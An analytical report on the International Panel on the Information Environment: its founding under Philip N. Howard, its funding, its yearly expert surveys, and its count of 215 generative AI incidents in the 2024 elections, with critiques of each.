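# The IPIE's Reports on AI and the Information Environment under Philip N. Howard

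## What the IPIE is and how it makes its reports

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) is a non-profit research organisation in Zurich. It convenes panels of academic researchers to review the evidence on threats to public information, and publishes the results for governments, companies and civil society. Philip N. Howard, an Oxford professor who studies the political use of social media, founded it with Sheldon Himelfarb, who then ran PeaceTech Lab, an American organisation that applies technology to peacebuilding.

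The information environment is the media, platforms, algorithms and institutions through which people receive, judge and pass on information. It includes national broadcasters, search engines' ranking systems and electoral commissions' websites as well as social media. Much of the IPIE's recent work concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, and synthetic content, which is any such material made or altered with generative AI.

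The IPIE issues statistical reviews, opinion surveys and policy submissions under the same name, so how far readers can rely on a document depends a good deal on who wrote it and what kind of document it is.

### Founding, and Howard's part in it

Howard and Himelfarb proposed the IPIE in 2021 at the first Nobel Prize Summit, which the US National Academy of Sciences and the Nobel Foundation organised. In 2022 the Sloan Foundation gave Balliol College, Oxford, $249,000 to form the panel, with Howard as the investigator. Thirty scientists met in Oxford that September to draft a mission statement and a procedure for reaching consensus, and a larger group met in Costa Rica the following February. The IPIE launched publicly at the Nobel Prize Summit in Washington in May 2023, and the founders registered it as a charity in the Canton of Zurich the same year.

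In 2023, Howard was the IPIE's co-founder and chair, according to Oxford Martin School's *International Panel on the Information Environment launches at 2023 Nobel Prize Summit* (2023) and Stellenbosch University (2023). By the end of 2024, Himelfarb was chair and Howard was president, according to the IPIE's *Board of Trustees*. Howard was still president in July 2026, when the IPIE (2026) quoted him under that title as it appointed a new chair for its panel on child protection.

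Each panel has its own chair, and even the short policy papers have their own writers, so being president does not make Howard the author of what the panels publish. Ann Kristin Glenster, for instance, wrote the IPIE's 2024 submission to the OECD. Howard's own contribution is clearest in the yearly expert surveys. He co-edited the 2025 report and is one of three people named on the 2026 edition. He also presents the organisation's findings in public, as he did with the 2024 survey in São Paulo, so his name tends to be associated with work that other people did.

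### Governance and money

The IPIE is a foundation under Swiss law, and a board of trustees governs it. Trustees serve three-year terms and oversee the foundation's ethics and finances, according to the IPIE's *Transparency & Accountability*. The board sits above a secretariat of about ten people, standing committees on methodology, ethics and membership, and the temporary panels.

The IPIE says it has over 500 researchers from 75 countries. These researchers are affiliates, who join by submitting a form. According to IPIE's *Join Us*, they may then be invited to sit on a panel, review drafts, advise on policy or help with fundraising. IPIE's *Membership Committee* adds that the committee recruits affiliates and advises on who should join which panel. The 500 are thus a pool of possible contributors, and the panel that worked on AI audits had 16 members. Nothing in the terms of affiliation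 commits the other affiliates to that panel's conclusions.

Most of the IPIE's publicly known funding comes from foundations. Ford Foundation's *International Panel on the Information Environment* records $700,000 of general support from April 2024 to March 2027. In December 2024 the IPIE (2024) announced $750,000 from the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism, towards three years of work that includes a panel on digital literacy and a summit in New York. The same month the IPIE (2024) announced $100,000 from the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation to bring in more scholars from outside the Global North. Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *International Panel on the Information Environment* records a grant of $50,000. Together with the Sloan money, these grants come to about $1.85 million. That total leaves out a grant for research on AI from Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder,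 which is listed in IPIE's *Announcements*. Oak Foundation's *Helping to build a healthy information sphere*, an account of its human rights funding, also features the panel.

The founders wanted financial independence from technology companies and governments, and this list fits that aim. But funders outside those two groups can also have views. In 2026 the IPIE won a grant from Safe Online, which funds work against the sexual exploitation of children on the internet, to assess how platform design and monetisation enable such abuse. The question is worded as if they do enable it, before the panel has reviewed the evidence. That may well be right, but the wording makes it harder for the panel to find that the effect is small.

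### From panel to publication

A typical panel runs for nine or twelve months, according to IPIE's *Our Scientific Panels*. Senior researchers chair it, members confer online and in person, and peer reviewers comment on the drafts. The IPIE can draw those reviewers from its own affiliates, the same pool that supplies the authors. Their review is a real check, but probably a weaker one than review by a journal with no stake in the result.

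Three kinds of publication come out of the process:

- A Synthesis Report is for experts. It brings together existing studies by systematic review, which means searching the literature by stated rules, or by meta-analysis, which means statistically pooling the results of many separate studies.
- A Technical Paper (the IPIE also uses "Technical Report") deals with a point of method or a single narrow question. The label is loose: the IPIE used it on LinkedIn for its submissions to the OECD and the European Commission, which are policy advice.
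- A Summary for Policymakers is a short version of a longer report, with recommendations, for officials. The summary of the 2024 expert survey came out in ten languages, from Arabic to Swahili.

A summary contains no evidence beyond what is in the full report, and it sometimes appears first. The audit panel released its recommendations for a global framework a month before the full report was due, so officials could read the recommendations before they could check the reasons for them.

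### The comparison with the climate panel

The IPIE's founders described it as "modeled after" the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for the world's governments since 1988. Their statement was quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *Global disinformation experts launch Int’l Panel on Information Environment*. Like the IPCC, the IPIE was meant to establish what researchers agree on, identify the gaps, and give the results to policymakers. It also took the phrase "Summary for Policymakers" from the IPCC.

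The IPIE and the IPCC differ most in the role governments play. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, governments and experts review the draft of its Synthesis Report and the summary at the same time. Governments then approve the summary. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, treats this endorsement as key to the IPCC's perceived success, because it makes states participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of its contents. The IPIE has no member states because its founders thought a steering committee of governments would not be credible on a subject where governments are often the ones spreading falsehoods or censoring. So it can publish within a year and say what it likes about any government. But no government has agreed to anything in an IPIE summary, and any of them can ignore it.

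In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *How to better study—and then improve—today's corrupted information environment*, Norton and Shapiro (2024) welcomed the IPIE but raised a more serious objection, that an IPCC-style body needs a developed research base to draw on and this field does not have one. The IPCC's first report, written between 1988 and 1990, drew on decades of standardised measurement, including carbon dioxide monitoring, weather balloons and 16 years of satellite imagery. Researchers on the information environment have almost no standard measures or shared tools, and little agreement on theory.

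Norton and Shapiro backed this with their team's survey of work published from 2017 to 2021 in ten leading journals across five disciplines, plus six general science publications. Forty-nine percent of the papers in the sample used data from Twitter (now X) alone, although it had only 436 million monthly users in 2021. YouTube, with 2.3 billion, attracted far less research, as did WeChat and Telegram. Sixty-five percent of the papers looked only at a Western democracy, and 60 percent analysed only English-language data. Relative to population, the United States, the European Union and Oceania had about twenty times as many papers as the rest of the world.

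These numbers matter for any IPIE report that pools published studies. A review can have authors from around the world and aim for global coverage, yet still be mostly about Americans on Twitter. Adding panel members from other regions helps with interpretation but doesn't make up for missing experiments.

Other scholars question the field's concepts. Uscinski and co-authors argued that research on misinformation needs more care over definitions and over how to establish what is false, partly to keep the field from becoming "political conflict by another name". In *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?* (Noema, 2025), researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics went further, arguing that the field had overstated the role of online misinformation in politics. This is awkward for the IPIE, whose inaugural announcement called algorithmic bias, manipulation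 and misinformation "a global and existential threat". The IPIE began by asserting the size of the threat, which is one of the things an assessment body would have to establish.

A field can have an assessment body before its findings are settled. The IPCC started work before scientists had settled how much of the warming was due to human activity, and its reports helped settle the question. The lack of common measurements is a harder problem, since two studies that define exposure or belief differently may not be comparable. Researchers need data to build common measurements, and access to it seems to be getting worse. In 2026 MediaWell, a research review site of the Social Science Research Council, described the field as "at a crossroads", with data access dissipating and funders' priorities shifting.

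The IPIE does not appear to have answered Norton and Shapiro directly. *Scientific Panel on Indexing the Information Environment* describes the nearest thing to a reply, a panel charged with identifying the key dimensions of a healthy information environment and evaluating existing indexes. The Knight grant helps pay for the panel. A common framework would meet part of the complaint about measurement, but it would not produce new data, and the critics say data is scarcest.

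Shapiro has long favoured a different model. He and Wanless proposed an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where scientists from many countries build and share instruments that none of them could afford alone. Shapiro disagrees with the IPIE more about what should come first than about the goal. A panel that synthesises research is the cheaper fix if useful studies already exist and officials haven't read them, but if the studies are too few and too narrow, the money would do more good collecting data. The publication counts support collecting data first for most of the world, and perhaps synthesis first for the United States.

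### Comparable bodies

The IPIE describes itself as "the only scientific body" that systematically organises, evaluates and elevates research with the broad aim of improving the global information environment. It repeated the claim in its 2026 press releases.

The claim is hard to reconcile with the existence of the International Observatory on Information and Democracy. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2022), an international organisation that promotes democratic rules for online information, published a design for the Observatory in September 2022, eight months before the IPIE's launch. The Observatory's planned functions, which included linking science to policy and synthesising research, were very close to the IPIE's own. Norton and Shapiro treated the two as parallel efforts on the IPCC model. IEU Monitoring (2024) reported that a Brazilian minister also named them together as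 research groups to bring into a climate information initiative. The IPIE could defend "only" by pointing to the word "scientific" or to some difference in method, but the sentence would mislead a reader who took it at face value.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a less direct rival. It published its first report, a preliminary one, on 1 July 2026. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), the panel has 40 members and is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, and its 50-page report covers seven areas, including human rights and democracy. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to IGP's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a notice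 from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. The panel covers all of AI, with public information as one subject among many, whereas the IPIE also studies media and platforms where AI is not the main issue. On generative AI and democracy, however, both now address the same officials, who have more reason to listen to the UN panel.

### Access to policymakers

The IPIE plainly gets a hearing. Whether it has changed any policy is a separate matter, and the evidence there is much thinner.

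The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, drew up a Recommendation on Information Integrity in 2024. An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment that member governments are expected to do their best to carry out. The IPIE (2024) made seven proposals in its submission. It proposed requiring platforms to conduct and publish research and to open their algorithms and moderation procedures to independent researchers, including those in the Global South. It also called on governments to act against bots that spread disinformation, and on industry to adopt stricter standards for traceable marks on AI-generated content.

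The OECD (2024) lists the IPIE, Reporters Without Borders and TikTok among twelve contributors who agreed to publish their input. The consultation closed on 28 November, and the OECD Council adopted the text on 17 December. Transparency and accountability were already among the draft's objectives before anyone commented, so their presence in the final version would not show that the IPIE had influenced it. To show influence, someone would need to trace a change between the draft and the final text to the IPIE's proposals.

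The European Commission's rules on researchers' access to platform data raise the same difficulty. The IPIE made a submission on the subject in late 2024. On 2 July 2025 the Commission adopted rules that open the internal data of nineteen very large platforms to approved researchers, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. The IPIE had asked for roughly this, but many other researchers had wanted it for years, so it is unclear how much credit the IPIE deserves. The rules could partly ease the shortage of data that Norton and Shapiro complained of, but the nineteen platforms do not include WeChat or Telegram, two of those they singled out as understudied.

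The IPIE has something closer to a working role in Brazil. Around the G20 summit of November 2024, the IPIE (2024) became a founding member of the advisory group to the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, which the Brazilian government set up with the UN and UNESCO. Its task is to advise on technical questions and to validate the process and results of the initiative's research. This gives it some say over the quality of the evidence, but not over what governments do with it. The IPIE's own systematic review of climate misinformation came out in June 2025, seven months after the launch, so it cannot have prompted the initiative.

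The IPIE introduces its 2025 Impact Report with the phrase "growing reach, deeper influence", and cites research publications, policy engagements, expert briefings and a larger network of affiliates. These are the IPIE's own activities and contacts, not changes to laws or platform rules.

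## The yearly surveys of experts, 2023 to 2026

Every year since 2023, the IPIE has surveyed researchers who study the information environment, asking what threatens it and whether they expect it to get better or worse. The share expecting it to get worse rose from 54 percent in the first round to about three in four in 2026. Respondents as a group probably did become more pessimistic, but the results are weaker evidence about researchers in general and much weaker evidence about the information environment itself.

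### Who answers, and about what

For the first survey, the IPIE invited researchers who had written a peer-reviewed journal article on the information environment, including work on algorithmic bias and deepfakes (synthetic content that imitates a real person). The IPIE's *Trends in the Global Information Environment* (2023) reports that the survey ran for four weeks in spring 2023, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Spanish, and that 289 researchers replied.

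By 2025 the IPIE was recruiting more widely. According to *Trust Under Threat* (2025), the IPIE found people through their articles, professional associations and academic networks, and sent targeted invitations to get a better spread of countries and disciplines. Respondents worked in fields such as communication, computer science, political science, sociology and law, and answered anonymously between 12 June and 7 July 2025. The IPIE received 438 replies, a response rate of 17 percent, which implies roughly 2,600 invitations.

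| Round | Researchers | Countries | Expect it to worsen | Time frame, as the IPIE described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 289 | 54 | 54% | "in 2024" |
| 2024 | 412 | 66 | 63% | "in the future" |
| 2025 | 438 | 76 | 72% | none stated |
| 2026 | 470 | 71 | about three in four | "over the next year" |

The 2026 figures come from the Social Science Research Council's *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026* (2026), which includes the IPIE's invitation to the launch webinar.

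The last column matters because a researcher could expect little change within a year and still expect decline "in the future", the phrase in the IPIE's *Expert Survey on the Global Information Environment 2024* (2024). If the questionnaire changed in the same way as these descriptions, the longer horizon could explain some of the rise from 54 to 63 percent. But the IPIE treats the four figures as one series, so the question may well have stayed the same while the wording of the publicity varied. The publicity was also imprecise in 2025, when the IPIE announced that experts had grown more pessimistic "for the third year in a row", although a series that began in 2023 could by then show only two increases.

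In 2023 the IPIE asked researchers about their countries of expertise, and its 2026 invitation also refers to "their respective countries". The headline percentage is therefore mostly an average of national judgements, which differ a lot, so it depends on which countries are in the sample. IPIE's *Global Information Environment Faces Escalating Threats, Experts Warn* (2024) reports that 75 percent of experts in "global majority" countries (roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East) were strongly pessimistic, while 63 percent of the whole sample expected things to worsen.

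### The main threats, in four different wordings

Social media platforms, or the people who own them, come at or near the top of the list of threats in every round. But the IPIE has reported this differently each year:

- In 2023, 33 percent of experts flagged social media platforms as a serious threat, according to the IPIE (2023). Politicians came close behind at 31 percent, though that figure covers only the experts who study democracies.
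- In 2024 respondents put the owners of platforms first, followed by local and foreign governments, politicians and political parties.
- In 2025, 75 percent rated the lack of platform accountability a "big or extreme" threat. Platform accountability is the degree to which companies that run social media and search must answer for how they select, moderate and spread content.
- In 2026 the IPIE reported that unaccountable platforms, "not generative AI", remained experts' biggest concern.

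The 33 percent in the first item and the 75 percent in the third aren't comparable, because the 2023 figure appears to count people who singled platforms out from a list, whereas the 2025 figure counts people who gave one problem a high score. If 100 researchers all considered platforms a big threat and 33 of them considered platforms the worst, the first kind of question would give 33 percent and the second 100 percent, with no change in opinion. Another 2023 figure, 66 percent, involves accountability, but it concerns the causes of problems with AI and content moderation, so it doesn't provide a baseline either.

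The wordings also refer to different problems. A platform is a service, an owner is a person or a company, and a lack of accountability is a gap in the rules. Someone could think Elon Musk is bad for X and still doubt that new regulation would help. In 2024, Howard defined owners as "billionaire entrepreneurs, foreign governments or parent companies" and warned of their "unchecked power". By that definition, a foreign government that controls a platform belongs in both of the top two categories.

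IPIE's *Trends in the Information Environment* (2025) states that warnings about platforms "have intensified". These percentages can't show whether that is true, but they do support a cruder finding, that researchers put platforms near the top however the IPIE words the question. The changes in wording make this finding somewhat more convincing, since it doesn't depend on one phrasing.

Below the top of the list, experts' answers depend on the political system they study, which a single global ranking doesn't show. In 2023, experts on autocracies saw serious threats from national governments, state-backed media and local news outlets, while experts on democracies worried about foreign interference. The first group was most concerned about misinformation on gender, the second about misinformation on climate science and the environment.

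Respondents also see some benefits in technology. In 2025 they said social media promoted political participation but worsened polarisation, and a large majority thought search engines had had positive effects. They also named the dominance of large private media companies as "by far" the main barrier to diverse voices. In each of the first three rounds, experts agreed that accurate information and diverse voices are the core features of a healthy information environment. In 2023, 66 percent chose accuracy as the most important feature and 50 percent valued diversity.

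### Generative AI

The 2024 round has the most detailed published results on AI. Sixty-three percent of respondents thought AI-generated video, voices, images and text had already harmed the information environment, and 67 percent worried about the effects of AI over the next five years. In answer to a separate question, 63 percent also expected the information environment to worsen. Respondents' fears about AI included amplified bias, easier misinformation and more harassment. They also hoped AI would help detect misleading content, support journalism and improve communication between cultures.

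By 2026 the IPIE was reporting growing concern over generative AI, "especially AI generated video". It also raised the newer subject of AI summaries in search results, and how they affect traffic to news sites and the range of viewpoints people see. These summaries complicate the 2025 results, in which respondents rated search engines well above AI, because they combine the two. If readers stop at the summary, search engines, which the experts liked best, could start to cause the harm they associate with AI. The survey can record that worry, but testing it would require data on what people click and read.

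### Working conditions and recommendations

The surveys are more reliable about researchers' own work, which respondents know at first hand. In 2023, 72 percent named lack of access to platform data as the major barrier to understanding the information environment. In 2024, 77 percent were worried about poor data access. In 2025, lack of research funding overtook data access as the top barrier, and in 2026 the IPIE still listed both.

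The 2025 round also asked about pressure on researchers. Thirty-four percent said they censored themselves on social media because they worried about their careers, with higher rates among those who focus on developing countries. Twenty-three percent feared losing funding, and the IPIE's wording seems to apply the same figure to harassment and doxxing (the publication of someone's private details). Researchers who have had such trouble may be especially keen to report it or especially wary of questionnaires, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

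The IPIE's recommendations follow the respondents' complaints fairly closely. In 2023 Howard urged regulators to move quickly and platforms to make more accurate information available before the coming elections. In 2024 the IPIE asked for better data access, support for independent media and more research across countries. Wendy Chun, who chaired its panel on AI audits, called for more transparent auditing systems. Digital Watch's *Social media owners, politicians, and governments top threats to online news trust* adds digital literacy programmes and fact-checking to the 2024 report's proposals. Sebastián Valenzuela (2025), the IPIE's chief science officer, described a growing consensus that AI audits and disclosing the use of AI are important in *Trust Under Threat*, a notice for the launch webinar.

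The case for data access is the best supported of these, because respondents can say with authority what stops them working. They would also benefit from it, as they would from more funding, though that doesn't make them wrong. The survey shows only that experts think literacy programmes, fact-checking and disclosure are good ideas.

### How much the yearly changes mean

Suppose the IPIE had drawn each year's respondents at random from all researchers in the field. Chance alone would then move the percentages a little from year to year. The usual 95 percent margin for the difference between two independent samples is

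1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p is the share who expect things to worsen and n is the number of respondents. For 2024 and 2025 the two terms under the root are 0.63 × 0.37 / 412, or about 0.00057, and 0.72 × 0.28 / 438, or about 0.00046. The square root of their sum is 0.032, so the margin is about 6 points. The rise was 9 points, which is more than chance would easily produce. The 9-point rise from 2023 to 2024 also clears its margin, of about 7 points. From 2025 to 2026 the margin is again about 6 points and the rise only about 3. The IPIE is right that 2026 is the highest level it has recorded, but on these numbers pessimism may simply have levelled off.

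The samples were not random, however, and only about 17 percent of the people the IPIE invited in 2025 responded. The margin of error does not account for the other 83 percent. Respondents who expected things to worsen made up 12 percent of everyone invited (72 percent of 17 percent). The share among everyone invited could therefore range from 12 percent, if no non-respondents agreed with them, to 95 percent, if all did. Neither extreme is plausible, but a modest difference between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to matter. If 60 percent of the non-respondents expected things to worsen, the share among everyone invited would be 62 percent, which is 10 points below the reported 72 percent and slightly below the 2024 figure.

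Steinert and Ruggeri (2020) found that highly cited scholars, women and area-studies scholars were less likely to respond to expert surveys. Low response among area-studies scholars is a particular problem here, because the IPIE asks about individual countries and they know those best. It is unclear whether the scholars who don't respond are more pessimistic or more optimistic than those who do.

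A low response rate distorts changes between years less than it distorts each year's percentages. If the same kinds of people don't respond every year, each percentage is off by a similar amount, and the error mostly cancels when years are compared. This works only if the sample is otherwise stable, and the IPIE changed both its recruitment and its mix of countries. If, for example, a third of the 2024 respondents studied global majority countries and 75 percent of them expected decline, then 57 percent of the rest must have expected it to give the overall 63 percent. With an even split between the two groups, the overall figure would have been 66 percent. The change in the sample alone would have produced a 3-point rise, as large as the one from 2025 to 2026.

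The 18-point rise from 2023 to 2025 is harder to dismiss, because it is more than twice its margin of error and only a drastic change in the sample could have produced all of it. Researchers in this field probably did become more pessimistic, though perhaps by less than 18 points.

### Opinion as a measure of the environment

Even a perfect sample would measure only what researchers believe. The outlook question also records the direction of the change they expect, not its size, so the figure would be 100 percent if every expert expected a slight decline. The rise from 54 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025 does not mean that conditions were a third worse, or worse at all, since more experts can come to expect a decline before any decline happens.

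The IPIE's own work on measurement supports this caution. The technical paper *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments* (Esser, Solis, Chan and twelve co-authors, 2026) compares ten published indexes that rate countries on their exposure to political misinformation and their capacity to withstand it. Most of the indexes use proxies, which may be structural (features of a country's institutions), perceptual (what people think is happening) or behavioural (what people do). Esser and colleagues therefore advise reading the scores as "comparative diagnostics" and not as estimates of how much disinformation there is. They warn against over-generalising from country rankings and recommend checking one measure against others.

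The expert survey is also a perceptual proxy, so the same advice should apply to it. For instance, one could check whether independent indicators fell in 2024 in the countries whose experts had predicted in 2023 that things would worsen. The shortage of common measures that Norton and Shapiro complained about makes this difficult. Without such a check, nobody knows how good these experts are at forecasting.

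### Other surveys of experts

A comparable study gives a reason to doubt such forecasts. Mahl and colleagues (2026), in *Conspiracy theories and misinformation in digital media*, questioned 47 scholars and practitioners from 13 countries between May and September 2022. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in successive rounds that build on the group's earlier answers. Forty-seven percent expected the information environment to worsen over the next five to ten years, 43 percent expected no real change and 11 percent expected improvement. The experts anticipated deepfakes but not the broader role that generative AI would play in misinformation, even though ChatGPT came out within months of the survey.

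The 47 percent is lower than any IPIE figure, but with so few people it could easily have been 10 points higher by chance. The time frame was also much longer, and the IPIE's first round came after ChatGPT's release, which may explain part of the gap. On remedies, a smaller group of 26 rated platform governance and journalism highest, at 3.50 on a four-point scale. Debunking and fact-checking came last at 3.04. That is still a favourable score, but the ranking suggests that fact-checking belongs lower among the remedies than a reader of the IPIE's 2024 proposals might assume.

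People surveyed in other professions mostly agree with the IPIE's respondents about platforms. Weikmann, Wouters, Tulin and colleagues (2026), in *On the same page?*, surveyed 92 academics, fact-checkers and journalists in a European network on disinformation in early 2025. Sixty-two percent strongly agreed that very large platforms are responsible for countering AI-generated disinformation. Fact-checkers felt this more strongly than academics, who put more of the responsibility on news users. Ninety percent expected AI-generated disinformation to cause confusion about what is real, yet most also agreed that alarm about it was part of the moral panics that greet new technologies. Many respondents were evidently both worried about AI and suspicious of the alarm around it, which a single percentage for "concern" can't show.

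*Disinformation in practice* (Altay et al., 2026) found a similar diagnosis among 106 French practitioners in the military, government, regulators, civil society and the media, who blamed platforms and the structures that amplify content more than public demand for it. The study is not fully independent of the IPIE's surveys, because Sacha Altay was lead author of the IPIE's 2024 survey report and co-edited the next one. An informal year-end poll is consistent with this diagnosis. Indicator's *Elon Musk is this year's king of digital deception* (2025) reports that 53 experts put Musk first when asked which chief executive had done most harm to the quality of online information.

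*The Mitigation Paradox* (Loth, Pahl and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 54 experts in 21 countries, conducted between July 2025 and March 2026, in which 78 percent rated video deepfakes about elections the single most urgent risk. This is compatible with the IPIE's result because the survey was about AI-generated disinformation and compared kinds of synthetic content across subjects such as politics and health. An expert could think unaccountable platforms were the bigger problem and still put election deepfakes first on this list. The two results show how much a "top threat" depends on the options researchers offer.

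The same 54 experts agreed much less about remedies. Government regulation received the most votes for most effective remedy, at 30 percent, but 15 percent called it the least effective. *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (2026), a journal article on the survey, also reports this. The experts split into two camps on media literacy. This is a problem for anyone who moves straight from the IPIE's threat rankings to its recommendations, because agreement about the threats may not extend to the remedies.

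### Press coverage

News coverage of the 2024 round repeated the findings with little scrutiny. Advanced Television's *Survey*, a trade-press story of 24 September 2024, follows the IPIE's press release almost word for word, but drops "only" from the IPIE's description of itself as "the only scientific, systemic, and global response" to the problem.

Digital Watch, a news site on digital policy, illustrated the finding about platform owners with reports that X favoured Musk's own posts, accusations that Meta neglected content in languages other than English, and suspicions about TikTok's ties to the Chinese government, which TikTok denies. It also reported that AI-generated video and voice manipulation were the top concerns about AI. But it described the rise in pessimism as an increase on "previous years", although there had been only one earlier survey, and it gave the number of experts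 without explaining how the IPIE had found them.

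## The count of generative AI incidents in the 2024 elections

In May 2025 the IPIE published a count of the political uses of generative AI that news media had reported around the 2024 national elections. It counted 215 incidents in 40 of the 50 countries it covered. The count is good evidence that people were using the technology in most of these elections. It can't show how much of this material voters saw or whether it changed any votes, and most of the debate since has been about those two questions.

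### How the count works

Inga Trauthig, a consulting scientist to the IPIE, led the analysis. Each incident in the database is one reported political use of generative AI around a 2024 national election. According to the IPIE (2025), which announced the paper on 27 May, these uses include deepfakes, precise targeting of voters, coordinated campaigns and foreign interference. The team drew the incidents from media around the world, and a scientific panel vetted them. The database records who used AI and how, and the paper assesses AI's role in campaign communication, public opinion and turnout.

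The 50 countries are those that held what the IPIE called competitive elections. Over 60 countries held national elections that year, according to *The Role of AI in the 2024 Elections* (2024) from Harvard's Ash Center, so the IPIE probably excluded ten or more. Leaving out elections with no real opposition makes sense because AI can hardly affect the result, but it also leaves out places where a government might use AI against its critics.

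A smaller project by the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) shows what such a count involves. For DGAP's *AI/Democracy Initiative*, researchers wrote search terms for each country in its own language and ran them through Cision, a media-monitoring service. They read the resulting articles and recorded each event once, however many outlets had covered it. They then sorted the events into six threat levels, five from a framework of the EU's diplomatic service and a sixth they added for political uses that fitted none of the others.

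Someone has to decide at each step which items count as one incident. Ten fake clips from one operation could be ten incidents or one, and the IPIE's database includes both coordinated campaigns and single deepfakes. The total of 215 is therefore a count of reported events, and the number of videos, images and messages involved could be far larger.

### What the IPIE found

The percentages below come from IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), and the numbers beside them were calculated by simple arithmetic.

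| Finding | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with at least one incident | 80% | 40 of 50 |
| Incidents that involved creating content | 90% | 194 of 215 |
| Source: unknown | 46% | 99 |
| Source: candidates and parties | 25% | 54 |
| Source: foreign actors | 20% | 43 |
| Source: others | 9% | 19 |
| Incidents described as harmful | 69% | 148 |

The 99 incidents with no known source make the other shares hard to interpret. If foreign actors were behind all of them, the foreign share would be 66 percent instead of 20. Candidates often put their names on what they publish, and foreign operations rarely do, so the count probably understates the foreign share (20 percent) more than the candidates' share (25 percent).

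The IPIE's web page says the 148 incidents were "described as" having a harmful role, while its press release says "cataloged as" and Trauthig said "portrayed as". "Described" and "portrayed" suggest that the IPIE took the judgement from the news reports, while "cataloged" sounds more like a decision by its own coders. In either case, the label refers to the role an incident appeared to play, not to a measured effect on voters. Trauthig acknowledged that it "remains difficult to measure the specific impact of GenAI".

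Trauthig also said that harmful misuse had "largely eclipsed" the potential benefits in 2024. The count is weak evidence for this, because newspapers are much more likely to report a fake video of a president than a campaign's use of AI to translate its leaflets. Harmful uses would therefore dominate a database of news reports even if they were a small minority of all uses.

### Some cases from 2024

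The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Adaptation and Innovation* (2025) opens with three cases that show how varied these uses were. In Venezuela, AI avatars presented independent news about the contested election, which let journalists hide their identities and avoid arrest. In South Africa, a deepfake showed Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the governing African National Congress won. In Britain, an AI avatar stood for Parliament.

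The Venezuelan avatars were clearly a beneficial use, though a count of competitive elections would include them only if Venezuela's election qualified as competitive. The Biden video was harmful. The British avatar is harder to classify because nobody pretended it was human.

A single harmful-or-not label handles such cases badly. Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026) offer a finer scheme in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*. They combined data from two projects that had tracked AI in the 2024 elections and provisionally identified seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. They use these practices to discuss separately whether the communicator is authentic and whether the content is correct. The Venezuelan presenters were artificial but the news was real, whereas the Biden video was false on both counts. A rule against all artificial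 presenters would also have applied to the Venezuelan journalists.

### What news reports leave out

DGAP's search returned the most articles for the United States and the fewest for South Africa, and the number of incidents followed the same order. DGAP acknowledges that its method has a selection bias, because it misses small events and those that stay on social media. The IPIE's figures presumably have the same bias, so some of the ten countries with no recorded incidents may have had fewer journalists looking for them. DGAP argues that the incidents the media cover are arguably the ones that matter most. This seems fair for public debate, but less so for rumours in private messaging groups.

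British figures suggest that the IPIE's total of 215 incidents, an average of 4.3 per country, is low. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, confirmed 16 viral cases in the 2024 UK general election, counting only disinformation and deepfakes. Britain may have had more incidents than most countries, or more people watching for them, but a full count of political uses worldwide would probably be well above 215.

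The IPIE presented its total of 215 incidents as proof of widespread use. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, treats the same total as lower than expected and reports it as "just 215" cases of deepfake disinformation. That description is wrong because the database also contains harmless incidents and some that involved no content creation.

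CIVICUS also cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan, who found no deceptive intent in 39 of 78 cases from a tracker run by the magazine *WIRED*. The IPIE, by comparison, classed 69 percent of its incidents as harmful. Both findings can be right, since a degrading fake image of a candidate can do harm even if nobody believes it.

Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries* describes another count, by an AI ethics observatory at the University of Girona. That count starts in 2023, and its "almost half" is a share of all the world's countries, so it isn't comparable with the IPIE's 80 percent.

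### Whether it affected the elections

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI had little effect on the 2024 election results. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their paper two months after the IPIE's. Altay also led the IPIE's 2024 survey report, in which most respondents thought AI content had already done harm, so the IPIE's contributors evidently disagree about this.

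Much of their evidence concerns how rare AI content was:

- In India, a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen.
- Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1 percent of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during the elections.
- At the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts the share was 1.35 percent of 1,695 checks, or about 23.
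- In the United States, the News Literacy Project put it at about 6 percent of the examples it tracked.

The Alan Turing Institute's findings were similar. Besides the 16 British cases, it found 11 viral cases in the European Parliament and French elections combined, and no evidence that such content had meaningfully affected the results. It also found that people had used AI to incite hatred against politicians and to spread confusion.

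These shares are compatible with the IPIE's results, because forty countries can each have a few incidents while AI makes up 1 percent of the misinformation in all of them. But the shares can also miss AI content, since fact-checkers choose what to examine and may not recognise convincing synthetic content.

Simon and Altay also draw on older research on persuasion. Kalla and Broockman's meta-analysis of 40 field experiments on American campaign contact and advertising estimated an average effect of zero on votes in general elections. If professional campaigns with large budgets barely change anyone's choice, a handful of fake clips probably won't either. The best-known possible exception is Slovakia in 2023, where a fake recording that implied electoral fraud by the pro-European candidate went viral two days before the vote, and the pro-Russian side won. Simon and Altay attribute the result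 mainly to distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling, which is plausible, but there is no way to know how the vote would have gone without the recording.

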